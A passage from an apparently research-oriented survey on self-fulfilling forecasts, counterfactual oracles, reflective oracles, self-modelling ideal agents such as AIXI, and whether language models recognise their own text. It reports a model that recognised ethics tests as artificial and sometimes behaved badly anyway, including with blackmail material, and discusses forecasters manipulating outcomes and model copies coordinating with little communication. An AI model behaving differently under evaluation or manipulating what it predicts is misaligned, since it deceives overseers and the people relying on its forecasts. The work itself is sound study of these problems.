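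The bank example lacked this incentive because small changes in the forecast didn't affect the depositors. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such cases are rare. If the influence varies smoothly and isn't specially arranged, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that rule out an outcome. With only two outcomes and a known limit on the influence, a suitable scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes. But the rewards for precision must then vary enormously, so an expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

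An accurate forecast can even have the worst score. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is the announced probability of heads. Repeated retraining leads to the fixed point of 0.5, where the expected loss is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Announcing certain heads or certain tails reduces the loss to 0.20. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) warns that methods that look for stable models can converge to the worst-scoring one.

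Sometimes no forecast is accurate. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. Some patients have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% is too high because it triggers the extra care, and a forecast of 20% is too low because it doesn't. Retraining makes the forecast jump back and forth, as Demski's mathematician feared. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, the highest that doesn't trigger the extra care, so the patients keep their 90% chance of dying. An accurate forecast, or fixed point, is guaranteed to exist if the chance of dying varies continuously with the forecast, but here it drops from 90% to 20% as soon as the forecast passes 70%.

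### The next token as a forecast about itself

Suppose a model has written "For lunch I'll have the" and gives "soup" a probability of 0.7 and "salad" 0.3. At a temperature of 1, the program samples from exactly these probabilities, so over many runs the next word is "soup" 70% of the time. The forecast is perfectly accurate. It would have been just as accurate at 0.2 and 0.8, or with all the probability on "gravel". For a distribution *q* over next tokens, *f*(*q*) = *q* whatever *q* is, so accuracy about its own output can't determine what a model should write. (At other temperatures, only even splits and certainties reproduce themselves, as with the imaginary coin flips.)

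A score for accuracy does not leave the choice open in the same way. If someone scored the model on its own samples with the logarithmic loss used in language-model training, its expected loss would be

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$$

This is the entropy of *q*, and it is zero whenever one token has all the probability. A model that chose its words to minimise this loss would write perfectly predictable text, but the loss could be equally low for "soup" and "gravel".

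A stated plan or intention can also make itself true, over many steps. If an agent writes "I'll rewrite the parser first and then the tests", it will probably do so, because texts that announce an order of work usually follow it. If it had announced the opposite order, it would probably have followed that instead. The need to be accurate rules out some plans, since a step can fail or the agent can stray from the plan, and "I'll have this fixed by noon" depends on the bug as well as the agent. But it doesn't determine which of the achievable plans to adopt.

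Many of an agent's sentences combine a plan with a claim about the world. If an agent writes "The bug is in the parser, so I'll start there," having that sentence in its context makes it more likely to start with the parser. Writing the sentence doesn't change where the bug is, though, so if the agent only guessed the location, treating that guess as established is self-delusion.

### How training selects a fixed point

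Pretraining uses fixed text, so the distribution in that text scores best. When the model samples, any distribution would be equally accurate about the output sampled from it, but pretraining has already determined which one the model uses. For example, the model writes "soup" 70% of the time because people did in the training text.

Things change if developers train a model on outcomes that it influenced. In ordinary gradient training, each update treats the outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. Reinforcement learning tries out different forecasts and strengthens those that scored well, so it also rewards a forecast for its effect on the outcome. For a score *S*, the two average updates follow

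$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[\nabla_p S(p,y)\big] \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla_p\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim f(p)}\big[S(p,y)\big]$$

The gradient on the left leaves out how *y* depends on *p*. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this update leads to a nearby fixed point if the forecast's influence is weak enough. The update on the right leads towards the best-scoring forecast, whether or not it is accurate.

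The table compares the coin that responds to a fifth of the forecast with the original bank, assuming a run has a probability of 0.10 when the newspaper prints nothing.

| Training | Coin: forecast of heads | Bank: forecast of a run |
|---|---|---|
| On records from before anyone published forecasts | 70% | 10% |
| On outcomes the forecasts influenced, treated as given | 75% | 5% or 80%, depending on the starting point |
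| By reinforcement learning on squared error | 83% | 5% |

For a model's own next token, the left-hand update is zero on average, because

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\nabla\log q(x) = \nabla\sum_x q(x) = \nabla 1 = 0$$

This is why training a model on exact samples of its own text has no systematic effect. The right-hand update would reduce entropy and push the model towards repeating itself.

Developers usually reward agents for completing tasks, though, not for predicting their own text. The reward then selects among plans that would all come true if adopted. In the card game, a player who always carries out the announced plan could accurately announce any sequence of cards, but the only sequence that always wins is three diamonds.

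Even without reinforcement learning, retraining can favour the more reliable of two self-fulfilling predictions, though the effect can be far too slow to matter. Suppose a machine names hats or scarves as next season's fashion, choosing at random with the probabilities in its current forecast, and then learns from what people wear. If it names scarves, people always wear scarves. If it names hats, they wear hats 99% of the time and scarves otherwise. The share of scarves in its records tends to rise, and in the limit it always names scarves. But by the growth equation for the urn, halving the remaining share of hats takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many seasons as the machine has already seen. If the hat prediction failed half the time, it would take only four times as many.

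### Forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose removing the reward for influence. An oracle here is an AI system that only answers questions. With some small probability, an erasure event *E* occurs, in which nobody sees the oracle's answer *o*. An automatic system waits for the true value *F* and scores the answer. In every other case people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. The reward is therefore

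$$R = I_E\,S(F, o)$$

where *I*<sub>E</sub> is 1 if the answer was erased and 0 otherwise. Since only erased answers count, the best answer is the expected value of *F* given that nobody reads it. The researchers call this design a counterfactual oracle. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because the actual world's state doesn't affect its reward.

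Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network forecast 6. An accurate published forecast would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on forecasts that were erased before anyone saw them, but stayed well above zero on published ones.

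So the proposal gives up accuracy about the actual world to remove the motive for manipulation, but its forecasts can still have effects. If the bank's risk without a forecast were 60%, the oracle would forecast 60%, and publishing this would raise the risk to 80%. Inaccuracy can be welcome in warnings, and *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that forecasts of possible risks should ideally prevent what they describe.

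The design also has practical limits. The oracle learns only from erased answers, so its users go without an answer each time it learns. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even when the answer is erased. And if people respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first may base its answer on a world in which they read the second oracle's answer.

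Pretraining resembles a setup in which every prediction is erased before anyone reads it. An agent can't work this way once it starts acting, because it needs to know what will happen if it adopts a plan. A forecast of what would happen if nobody, including the agent, read the plan is little help.

Hudson instead suggests asking for a forecast for each possible action and making forecasters compete. In the hospital, a lone forecaster could lie by saying that patients given extra care would have more than a 90% chance of dying. The hospital would then withhold the care, and the forecaster would be scored on its honest forecast of 90% for patients without it. Its expected loss would be 0.09, compared with 0.16 for an honest forecast of 20% if the hospital gave the care. If each of two forecasters instead receives its own score minus the other's, neither gains by making the outcome more predictable,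 because that improves both scores equally. Assuming that the forecasters know the true probabilities, Hudson proves that the decision-maker picks its preferred action in every equilibrium, given a suitable rule for choosing the action. In experiments in a toy environment, this training made forecasts more accurate and could remove manipulation that a model had already learned.

### Three views of language models

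janus's consequence-blindness view fits pretraining well, but a pretrained model could still issue a self-fulfilling forecast. A model trained on old records may know from those records that newspapers can cause bank runs. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that such a model might try to match its forecast to its beliefs while the forecast changes those beliefs, a process that can come to rest only at a fixed point. The choice of fixed point would then depend on where the process started, not on which one scored best.

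Consequence-blindness could also fail without training on influenced outcomes. Hudson notes that a model might search internally for the forecast with the best expected score, or that developers might keep whichever of several models had the best record.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, expect the change to go further. They draw on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which a brain reduces the gap between what it predicts and what it senses by revising its predictions and by acting on the world. Someone who expects to be warm but finds the room cold can revise that expectation or light a fire. They argue that language models already act on the world, because people follow the models' advice and publish the text they produce. But in 2023 the effects of those actions mostly didn't return to the models, because developers trained a new generation only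 about once a year and it learned little from its predecessor's deployment.

Kulveit and colleagues foresaw three ways to close this loop: training new models on web text that older models wrote, fine-tuning models on conversations with users, and updating them continuously while people use them. They predicted that a tighter loop would make models more aware of themselves and lead them to change the world to match the models' predictions, even if nobody intended to make them more like agents.

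The paper reports no experiments, and the mathematics of training supports only part of its prediction. If students copy a model's explanation of a formula onto web pages, the next model trained on those pages will learn to give the same explanation. The world then matches the model's output more closely, without anyone having rewarded the model for changing it. But ordinary training doesn't account for the model's effect on those pages. It therefore leads towards a fixed point but doesn't favour more predictable fixed points, except through the kind of slow selection that favoured scarves. A model would need something stronger, such as reinforcement learning on prediction error, to develop a drive to make the world predictable. Today's agents learn from the results of their actions, but mainly through rewards for completing tasks.

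*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, goes further and defines actions as beliefs that are more likely to come true when the predictor holds them. For example, someone who believes "I grab that glass of water" will reach for the glass. A goal is something that the predictor expects and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal, but "the sun will rise" isn't, because it would happen anyway. Since believing "I will be hydrated" also makes it more likely, the essay narrows actions to a smallest set of self-fulfilling beliefs through which all the others take effect.

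The essay's main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro in tests of ethical behaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the model often recognised a scenario as artificial and sometimes behaved badly anyway, in about a quarter of cases according to the essay. It was more likely to behave badly if it took the scenario for a puzzle or simulation, and it tended to behave well if it suspected a trap. In one case, it called the prompt a safety test with blackmail material and wrote that this "perfectly fits the scenario". The essay argues that a model with stable preferences would choose the same outcome in every setting, whereas a predictor works out what kind of story it is in and continues it.

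That is a reasonable interpretation, but a model trained to satisfy graders might also break rules in a puzzle and avoid a trap because it has guessed what each test rewards. The definition of action also fits any next-token sampler rather too easily, since predicting a token always makes it more likely. The essay acknowledges that it lacks a full mathematical model and has trouble with long-term goals. For example, an athlete can train for years for an Olympic medal without expecting to win one.

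### Experiments that could separate these views

The coin is a simple starting point. A model that ignores its influence should forecast 70%, an accurate one 75%, and one that uses its influence to improve its score 83%. But a capable model could calculate any of these numbers, so a single prompt would mainly show how it interpreted the instructions. A better experiment would start copies of one base model with different forecasts about something like the bank, then train them, without reinforcement learning, on outcomes that their forecasts influenced.

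If each copy settled at the fixed point nearest its start, that would support the view that ordinary training does not take the consequences of predictions into account. If all the copies moved to the most predictable fixed point, that would support Kulveit and colleagues' prediction. Repeating the experiment with reinforcement learning on accuracy would check whether the researchers could detect a preference for the most predictable fixed point.

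The self-predictor view needs a different test, because it concerns what a model believes about itself. Researchers could train a model on documents reporting that it usually picks the left of two options, then offer it a slightly larger reward for picking the right. A self-predictor should pick the left more often than before, while an agent that only pursues reward should pick the right. The essay cites a related experiment in which changing a model's described identity affected harmful behaviour about as much as changing its assigned goal. But that description was in the system prompt, so the model may have followed it as an instruction. The new experiment would also need a control group trained on the same reports about a different model. If those reports shifted the choice just as much, imitation would explain the result without the model believing anything about itself.

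## Ideal agents that must include themselves among their hypotheses

A language model might predict its own behaviour badly just because it is small or poorly trained. Theorists rule out these causes by studying idealised agents with unlimited computing power, and ask whether even a perfect reasoner could learn to predict a world that contains itself.

### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Solomonoff induction predicts a sequence by considering, roughly, every program that could have produced it. Each hypothesis ν starts with a weight of 2<sup>−K(ν)</sup>, where K(ν) is the length in bits of its shortest description. The prediction comes from the weighted mixture

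$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)$$

Solomonoff's predictor is a weighted mixture of a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis that takes ten more bits to describe than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Bayes' rule then shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predict the data well. The list contains every distribution that a program can approximate from below, by printing lower bounds that keep rising towards the right probabilities. A program can approximate the mixture in the same way, so the predictor is on its own list.

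AIXI turns this predictor into an agent. Its hypotheses are environments, which take in actions and return percepts (observations and rewards). It chooses the action with the highest expected total future reward under a mixture of these environments. This requires comparing expected rewards that a program can only approximate. No program can approximate the resulting choices from below, so AIXI is not among its own hypotheses.

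When AIXI is alone in its environment, it doesn't need a hypothesis about its own actions, because it treats them as free choices. But if the environment contains another AIXI agent, the true environment is not among its hypotheses, so the usual guarantee that a Bayesian agent's predictions become accurate no longer applies.

### A machine that contradicts its predictor

Suppose a program runs a predictor on everything the program has printed so far, then prints whichever bit the predictor assigns the lower probability (or 0 if there is a tie). The predictor never assigns a probability above 1/2 to the bit that the program prints next. The program's output is computable whenever the predictor is, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence.

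A more powerful predictor doesn't help if the contrary machine can use it too. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) point out in *Reflective Oracles* that this applies even to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A machine with this device can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict other machines that use the device.

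Their solution is an oracle that answers some questions at random. A reflective oracle *O* takes a program *M*, which may itself consult *O*, and a number *p*. It answers whether *M* prints 1 with probability greater than *p*, following two rules:

$$P(M^O = 1) > p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers yes} \qquad\qquad P(M^O = 1) < p \;\Rightarrow\; O \text{ answers no}$$

If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

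Suppose the contrary machine queries the oracle on whether it will print 1 with probability above 1/2, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle would be wrong if it always gave the same answer, since the machine would always print 0 after a yes and 1 after a no. The oracle can randomise only if the machine prints 1 with probability exactly 1/2, so the only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time.

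Randomising could also have solved the problem in the intensive care unit where no forecast was accurate. If the staff had given extra care to a randomly chosen two in seven of the patients with a forecast of exactly 70%, that forecast would have been right.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can answer consistently about all such programs at once. They also showed that agents who use it to predict each other play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In Matching Pennies, for example, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each agent plays heads half the time, and the randomness comes from the oracle's answers.

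No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) showed in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a program can approximate one with guesses that eventually converge on the right answers, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. They describe their solution as purely theoretical.

### A grain of truth about other players

The grain of truth problem comes from game theory. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player's prior gives some weight to the strategies the others actually use, but this condition is surprisingly hard to meet.

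Suppose Ann and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use, and each works out the best reply. If Ann's reply isn't on Bob's list, he can add it, but this changes his beliefs and may change his own best reply to one that isn't on Ann's list. If she adds that reply, hers may change again. To avoid this, each player's list must already contain the other's best reply, which depends on the other's own list. Lists that each contain only the other player's strategy from a single equilibrium would work, but the players would then have nothing to learn about each other.

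Programs with access to a reflective oracle provide a much richer list. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs one that contains every computable strategy and the best replies for every reasonable prior over the list. Players who have such priors and know the rules of a repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium. If they don't know the game, ordinary Bayesian players may keep playing badly, and the guarantee requires Thompson sampling, the method that kept the bandit player from repeating its first guess.

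### Joint AIXI and the copying environment

The most direct way to make AIXI predict itself is to apply Solomonoff induction to its whole history, with actions and percepts in one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It predicts each percept by conditioning on all earlier actions and percepts, including its own latest action, and plans with those predictions. A language-model agent also reads its own outputs and its observations as one sequence in its context.

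They tested it on about the simplest environment there is, which returns each action as the next percept. If the agent outputs 1, it receives 1. Ordinary AIXI always gives the full sequence of correct percepts at least the probability that it initially gave to the copying environment. For joint AIXI, Wyeth and Hutter proved that there is an infinite sequence of actions for which

$$\prod_{t=1}^{n} \xi(e_t = a_t \mid a_1 e_1 \dots a_t) \;\to\; 0 \quad \text{as } n \to \infty$$

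On this sequence, the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will match its action, although a person would spot the pattern almost immediately.

Wyeth and Hutter's theorem assumes that an adversary chooses the actions because joint AIXI, like AIXI, isn't among its own hypotheses, which makes it hard to guarantee anything about its actions. No program can generate a harmful sequence of actions, because the predictor would then learn the whole history. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

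A small change to the predictor, called normalisation, also removes the failure. Some programs stop, or run forever without printing another symbol, so the mixture's probabilities for the possible next symbols add up to less than 1. Normalisation divides each probability by their total. Wyeth and Hutter show that the normalised predictor learns every deterministic environment of the kind AIXI considers, whatever the actions. So in the copying environment, almost all of joint AIXI's missing confidence was going to the possibility that no percept would come, rather than to the wrong percept. It is an open question whether the result extends to environments with randomness, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it does.

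The predictor would fail in the same way if someone else had chosen the same actions, so by the two-part test the theorem isn't really about self-reference. Self-reference only explains why the agent's actions might fall outside its hypotheses.

### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps separate beliefs about the environment and its own policy. At each step, it picks the action that looks best if its self-model chooses all the later ones, rather than planning the whole future itself. It then updates the self-model on its own improved choices, so it can base the next choice on a better forecast of its behavior. Retraining had a similar effect in the card game.

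Under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually acts as well as AIXI. One assumption is that its real policy is among those it considers, and Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to meet it. But meeting this assumption isn't enough for Self-AIXI to act as well as AIXI. Suppose Self-AIXI plays the card game and is nearly certain that after opening with a diamond it would pick the other two cards at random. It values the diamond at 1/4 and a heart at 1/2, so it always opens with a heart. After a diamond it would actually play two more and win, but it never finds this out.

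Meulemans and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI can fail permanently even with a prior that favours simple hypotheses. They chose a particular programming language for measuring simplicity, so the proof doesn't show that the failure is common. But it does refute a conjecture by Catt and colleagues that the remaining assumption holds for all reasonable sets of hypotheses.

### Universes that contain the agent

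Meulemans and colleagues go further than Self-AIXI by combining the two sets of beliefs. Their agent's hypotheses are universes, each of which gives probabilities for the agent's actions as well as its percepts. After a history *h* and an action *a*, the agent predicts the next percept *e* by

$$\rho(e \mid h, a) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h, a)\,\lambda(e \mid h, a), \qquad w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

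Here *w* is the weight of a universe λ. The fraction raises the weight of universes in which the agent was likely to take this action. It plays the same role as the factor P(*a* | θ) in the prize-or-frog problem, so this agent does treat its own choices as evidence about the rest of the world.

The agent's prior has a grain of truth if there is a constant *C* > 0 such that ρ(*h*) ≥ *C* · υ(*h*) for every finite history *h*, where υ is the true universe, including the agent. The convergence theorem then guarantees that the agent's predictions about its percepts and its own actions approach the true probabilities. The expected error over all time, measured as KL divergence, is at most −log *w*(υ). If the true universe starts with a weight of one in a thousand, this bound is about 10 bits.

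The condition is unusually hard to meet because the agent's choices depend on its prior. Changing the prior can change what the agent does, and therefore the truth that the prior has to include.

Meulemans and colleagues meet the condition in two ways. They extend reflective oracles to universes that contain the agent, and they introduce the reflective universal inductor, a mixture over programs that can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions. They prove that a consistent version exists. If a program in the mixture queries the oracle for the bit to which the mixture assigns higher probability and prints the other one, the convergence theorem implies that the forecast eventually settles at exactly 1/2.

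| | Reflective oracle | Reflective universal inductor |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answers | How likely a particular program is to print 1 | How likely the mixture considers the next bit |
| Probability lost to programs that never print | Goes to 0 or 1 arbitrarily | Stays out of the prediction |
| Priors | Can differ between agents | The same for every agent |
| Planning | Can extend over an infinite future | Covers a limited number of steps, which can grow over time |

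### A belief that the agent never tests

The convergence theorem covers only what the agent actually does. Its beliefs about what would follow from other actions can stay wrong forever.

Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers each day. The left lever actually gives a reward of 1, and the right lever gives 2. The agent gives half its prior weight to a universe in which it always pulls left and gets 1 each day. It spreads the other half over universes in which it pulls left for some number of days, then pulls right, and from then on gets nothing. Pulling right would convince it that it lives in one of these bad universes, so it pulls left. Each day goes as it predicted, and it becomes more certain that it is in the universe where it always pulls left. Its prior even has a grain of truth, because the world does contain an agent that always pulls left and gets 1.

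Meulemans and colleagues prove that this can happen with any behaviour. For every environment and every deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy look best, and experience never contradicts those beliefs. An agent that doesn't treat its actions as evidence can also get stuck, if it wrongly believes that the right lever causes disaster. But treating actions as evidence adds another way to get stuck, since the agent can know that a lever is harmless and still treat pulling it as evidence that the world is bad.

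Curiosity offers some protection, because a Bayesian agent will try an action if it expects the information to outweigh any loss, but not if it expects catastrophe. Thompson sampling forces more exploration and can guarantee that agents that model themselves as separate from their environment eventually act optimally. Meulemans and colleagues haven't yet extended this guarantee to agents that include themselves among their hypotheses. They also warn that random exploration can disable an agent. The guarantee still holds in that case, because every policy counts as optimal for an agent that can no longer affect anything.

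### Whether an agent's choice is evidence about its twin

The case for treating actions as evidence is strongest when an agent faces a copy of itself. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two identical agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that an agent would most like to learn it had taken, and evaluates actions with ρ(*e* | *h*, *a*). If an agent learns that it has cooperated, it learns that its twin has too, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, and evaluates actions with ρ(*e* | *h*, do(*a*)), so acting doesn't change the weights of the universes. Since one agent's choice doesn't affect the other's, defecting earns 1 more whatever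 the twin does.

Meulemans and colleagues also consider agents that don't know whether they are copies. Let *c* be an agent's probability that the other player is a copy. Cooperating gains 1 against a copy and loses 1 against an independent player, so its expected advantage is

$$c \times 1 - (1-c) \times 1 = 2c - 1$$

An evidential agent that cares only about the current round therefore cooperates once *c* exceeds 1/2. Suppose two copies start at *c* = 0.25, and each expects an independent player to defect half the time. Both defect in the first round. A copy was certain to make the same choice, so the odds that the other player is a copy double, and *c* rises to 0.40. After another round of defection, *c* reaches 0.57, and both agents start cooperating.

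They argue for the evidential approach because an agent's decision is part of the universe it is predicting. Nothing outside that universe sets the action, so the do-operator discards information. They accept causal decision theory for an agent that is separate from the system it models. They also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours universes with similar agents, because a universe with two identical agents takes about half as long to describe as one with two unrelated agents of the same complexity. They prove that a Solomonoff prior always links an agent's policy to its environment in some way.

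This simplicity argument gives only limited support for cooperation, because a link between agents doesn't by itself favour it. A universe in which the other player always does the opposite takes just a few more bits to describe than one with an exact copy, and in that universe cooperating would mean the other player defects.

Including itself among its hypotheses doesn't determine which decision theory an agent follows either. The agents that Fallenstein and colleagues built with reflective oracles are part of the world they model, yet they use causal decision theory and would defect against a twin. When agents have to learn their rewards from experience, an observer can't tell from their cooperation which theory they follow. Meulemans and colleagues describe a causal agent that cooperates because it falsely believes its choice makes the other player do the same.

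### Two different cases

Ortega and colleagues argued for interventions with the prize-or-frog problem in mind, where the prize's location influences the expert's choice but not the model's. In the twin game, the program that both agents run influences both choices. Since an action is evidence about a hidden fact that helped to produce it, each agent's action is evidence about the shared program.

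An agent with a grain of truth can learn whether it chooses as well as the expert. Suppose it is guessing in the prize-or-frog game, but its prior gives probability 0.9 to choosing as well as the expert and 0.1 to guessing. Conditioning on its first choice, it forecasts the prize with probability 0.95, when the true probability is 1/2. The first frog rules out the expert hypothesis, and its forecast is 1/2 from then on. The imitator trained on the expert's records is deluded because it lacks a grain of truth about itself. It has no hypothesis under which anyone finds a frog, so it can't recover in this way.

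So each approach is right about its own example but can go wrong if applied to everything. Suppose two copies of a model open boxes in separate rooms to look for a prize, and get a bonus if they pick the same number. A copy's choice may be evidence about the other copy's choice, but not about where the prize is. A copy that treats every action as an intervention would ignore the evidence about the other copy. A copy that conditions on its choice as if the expert had made it would use that evidence, but would also mistake the choice for evidence about the prize.

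How much an agent's choice reveals about a copy's choice depends on what the agent already knows. In the framework of Meulemans and colleagues, players within any one universe choose independently given the history, and their choices are correlated only through the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. If two copies of a language model both know that they pick box 1 with probability 1/2, and a program samples each choice separately, one copy's draw gives no evidence about the other's. If the copies instead ran at temperature zero with identical contexts, their choices would always match.

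Causal and evidential decision theorists still disagree about the twin prisoner's dilemma, even when they agree on every fact. Causal decision theorists hold that the agent can no longer influence its twin's choice, so defecting must be better. Evidential decision theorists point out that agents who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 2. Experience can't easily settle the disagreement, because once both twins always cooperate, neither tests its belief that the other would defect if it defected itself. The belief about the right-hand lever is untested in the same way, though this one happens to be true for an exact copy.

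### What carries over to language models

Meulemans and colleagues think that large numbers of agents based on the same model might use their similarity to coordinate with very little communication.

On one account, a model benefits from reading its own reasoning because writing it gives the model more computation to approximate the right inference. For example, when a model writes out what another agent expects of it, the text contains no new observations about the world. An ideal Bayesian would therefore gain nothing from it, but the extra computation can improve the model's forecast.

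These guarantees don't carry over to language models. The ideal agents are incomputable and update by exact Bayesian inference over one unbroken stream of experience. It is an open problem whether gradient descent on separate pieces of text, followed by in-context learning, can produce the same ability to anticipate a changing world. The ideal agents must also share an oracle that works out in advance a consistent set of answers to all their questions about each other, and separately developed systems have nothing like it.

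Meulemans and colleagues expect that any practical system will probably lack a grain of truth, and they don't know whether this would make its predictions slightly worse or cause them to fail badly. Retraining a model on its own attempts, as in the padlock experiment, gives it examples of how it really behaves. But each round of training also changes the model, which changes the behaviour it has to predict.

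## Whether models recognise and predict their own outputs

Ideal agents that model themselves don't have to work out which parts of their history are their own actions, because actions and percepts come in a fixed order. A language model reads its own outputs and all other text as one stream of tokens. Chat labels mark some of this text as the model's, but other people can write in the model's turn, and the model's own words can come back as a tool's output. A model can treat its outputs as actions only if something distinguishes them from the other text it reads.

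A language model has no direct memory of having written a word. Its internal activity depends only on its weights and the tokens in its context, so it would make the same later predictions if someone else had typed the same tokens in the same places. It can judge whether it wrote a passage only from labels and from whether the passage is what it would have written there.

### Greater certainty when reading its own text

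G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in models' next-token forecasts. They measured the entropy of each forecast, which is zero when the model is certain and 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. (The unit is the nat, which comes from using natural logarithms.)

Five chat models from different developers answered the same 20 questions, such as how airplanes stay in the sky. Each model then read all the answers, including its own, and the researchers averaged its entropy over the tokens. Every model was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. One model writing more predictable text wouldn't explain this, because the other four should then have been more certain when reading that model's answers than their own.

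The gap grew with model size, from essentially zero at two billion parameters to 0.1–0.4 nats at around 70 billion. A gap of 0.1–0.4 nats is roughly the difference between choosing among 10 equally likely tokens and choosing among 11 to 15.

In the same study, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web pages. This difference is much larger than the previous one, but it can't be used to measure self-recognition because web pages differ from chat replies in subject, style and format as well as authorship.

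When Llama's base model, the version before post-training, read the same answers, the chat version's answers no longer stood out. This is a useful control, but the base model hadn't written any of the answers. A more direct test used OLMo-3 32B, which has a public checkpoint from each stage of training. Each checkpoint read its own answers and those of the five chat models.

| Training so far | Own text in the assistant's turn | Own text in the user's turn or without labels |
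|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | No clear gap | No clear gap |
| Plus example answers | Lower entropy than other text | Higher entropy than other text |
| Plus pairs of better and worse answers | Lower | Lower |
| Plus reinforcement learning | Lower, with a wider gap | Lower, with a wider gap |

The effect appeared before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't require training on the model's own outputs. G. and Lindsey found this surprising and don't have a full explanation.

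The result for the base model is roughly what one would expect in theory. A perfect learner's samples have the same distribution as its training text, so nothing in them could identify them as its own. Post-training gives a model a narrower style, which probably makes its text easier to recognise. A base model's answers are likely to be messier than a chat model's, though, and this could hide a small effect.

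### From surprise to certainty

Part of the explanation seems to be that a model rarely assigns low probability to its own text. The surprisal of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave it. If the model samples the token from its own predicted distribution, the expected surprisal equals the entropy of that distribution. Text from another source usually has higher surprisal.

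To see how surprise affects the next forecast, G. and Lindsey took a fixed context and added a single token, which they varied from very likely to unlikely. The change in entropy, Δ*H*, approximately followed a straight line:

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S-H}{H} + \beta$$

The slope *a* was similar for the chat model starting a reply and for both the chat and base models reading web text. In all three cases, a more surprising token left the model less certain. The constant β was close to zero on web text but strongly negative at the start of a chat reply, where the model became more certain even after a token that was exactly as surprising as it should have expected. The researchers measured this only for the first token of a reply. That token may determine much of how the reply opens, so the model's uncertainty may not keep falling at the same rate.

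The researchers also changed the model's internal activity. Pushing it towards patterns associated with high surprise raised the entropy of the forecast, and pushing it towards patterns associated with low surprise reduced that entropy. Patterns that tracked entropy itself had almost no such effect. Some of what looks like self-recognition could therefore be a reaction to a run of unsurprising tokens, with no concept of authorship.

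### Choosing a topic before the first word

A chat model also seems to settle on what it will say before it starts. G. and Lindsey made eight vague requests, such as asking for a food and why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each. For every request, Llama's chat version covered fewer topics than its base version, and its most common topic came up more often.

They then started the model's answer with a few words it had written itself when asked to describe a particular topic, such as "Haggis is" for haggis. For all eight topics, the chat model was less certain in the rest of its answer when this opening followed the vague request than when it followed the specific one. The base model showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because the opening narrowed down a choice that was still open.

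The model had written the words about haggis in both cases, so its certainty depended on whether they fitted what it was about to say, not just on whether they were its own.

### Asking a model whether it wrote a text

Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested whether models could recognise their own writing. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, and then judged the whole collection. When asked whether they had written a text, they were right 82% of the time for the shorter texts and 72% for the longer ones, but always answering no would have been right 90% of the time. When they had to pick the author from a list of all ten models, they were right just over 10% of the time, about the same as guessing.

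Many answers reflected assumptions about AI models more than the text itself. For the longer texts, 97.7% of the guesses named a GPT or Claude model, although these models had written only 40% of them. GPT-5 tended not to claim authorship without certainty. In one case, it ruled itself out on the grounds that GPT-5 hadn't been released yet.

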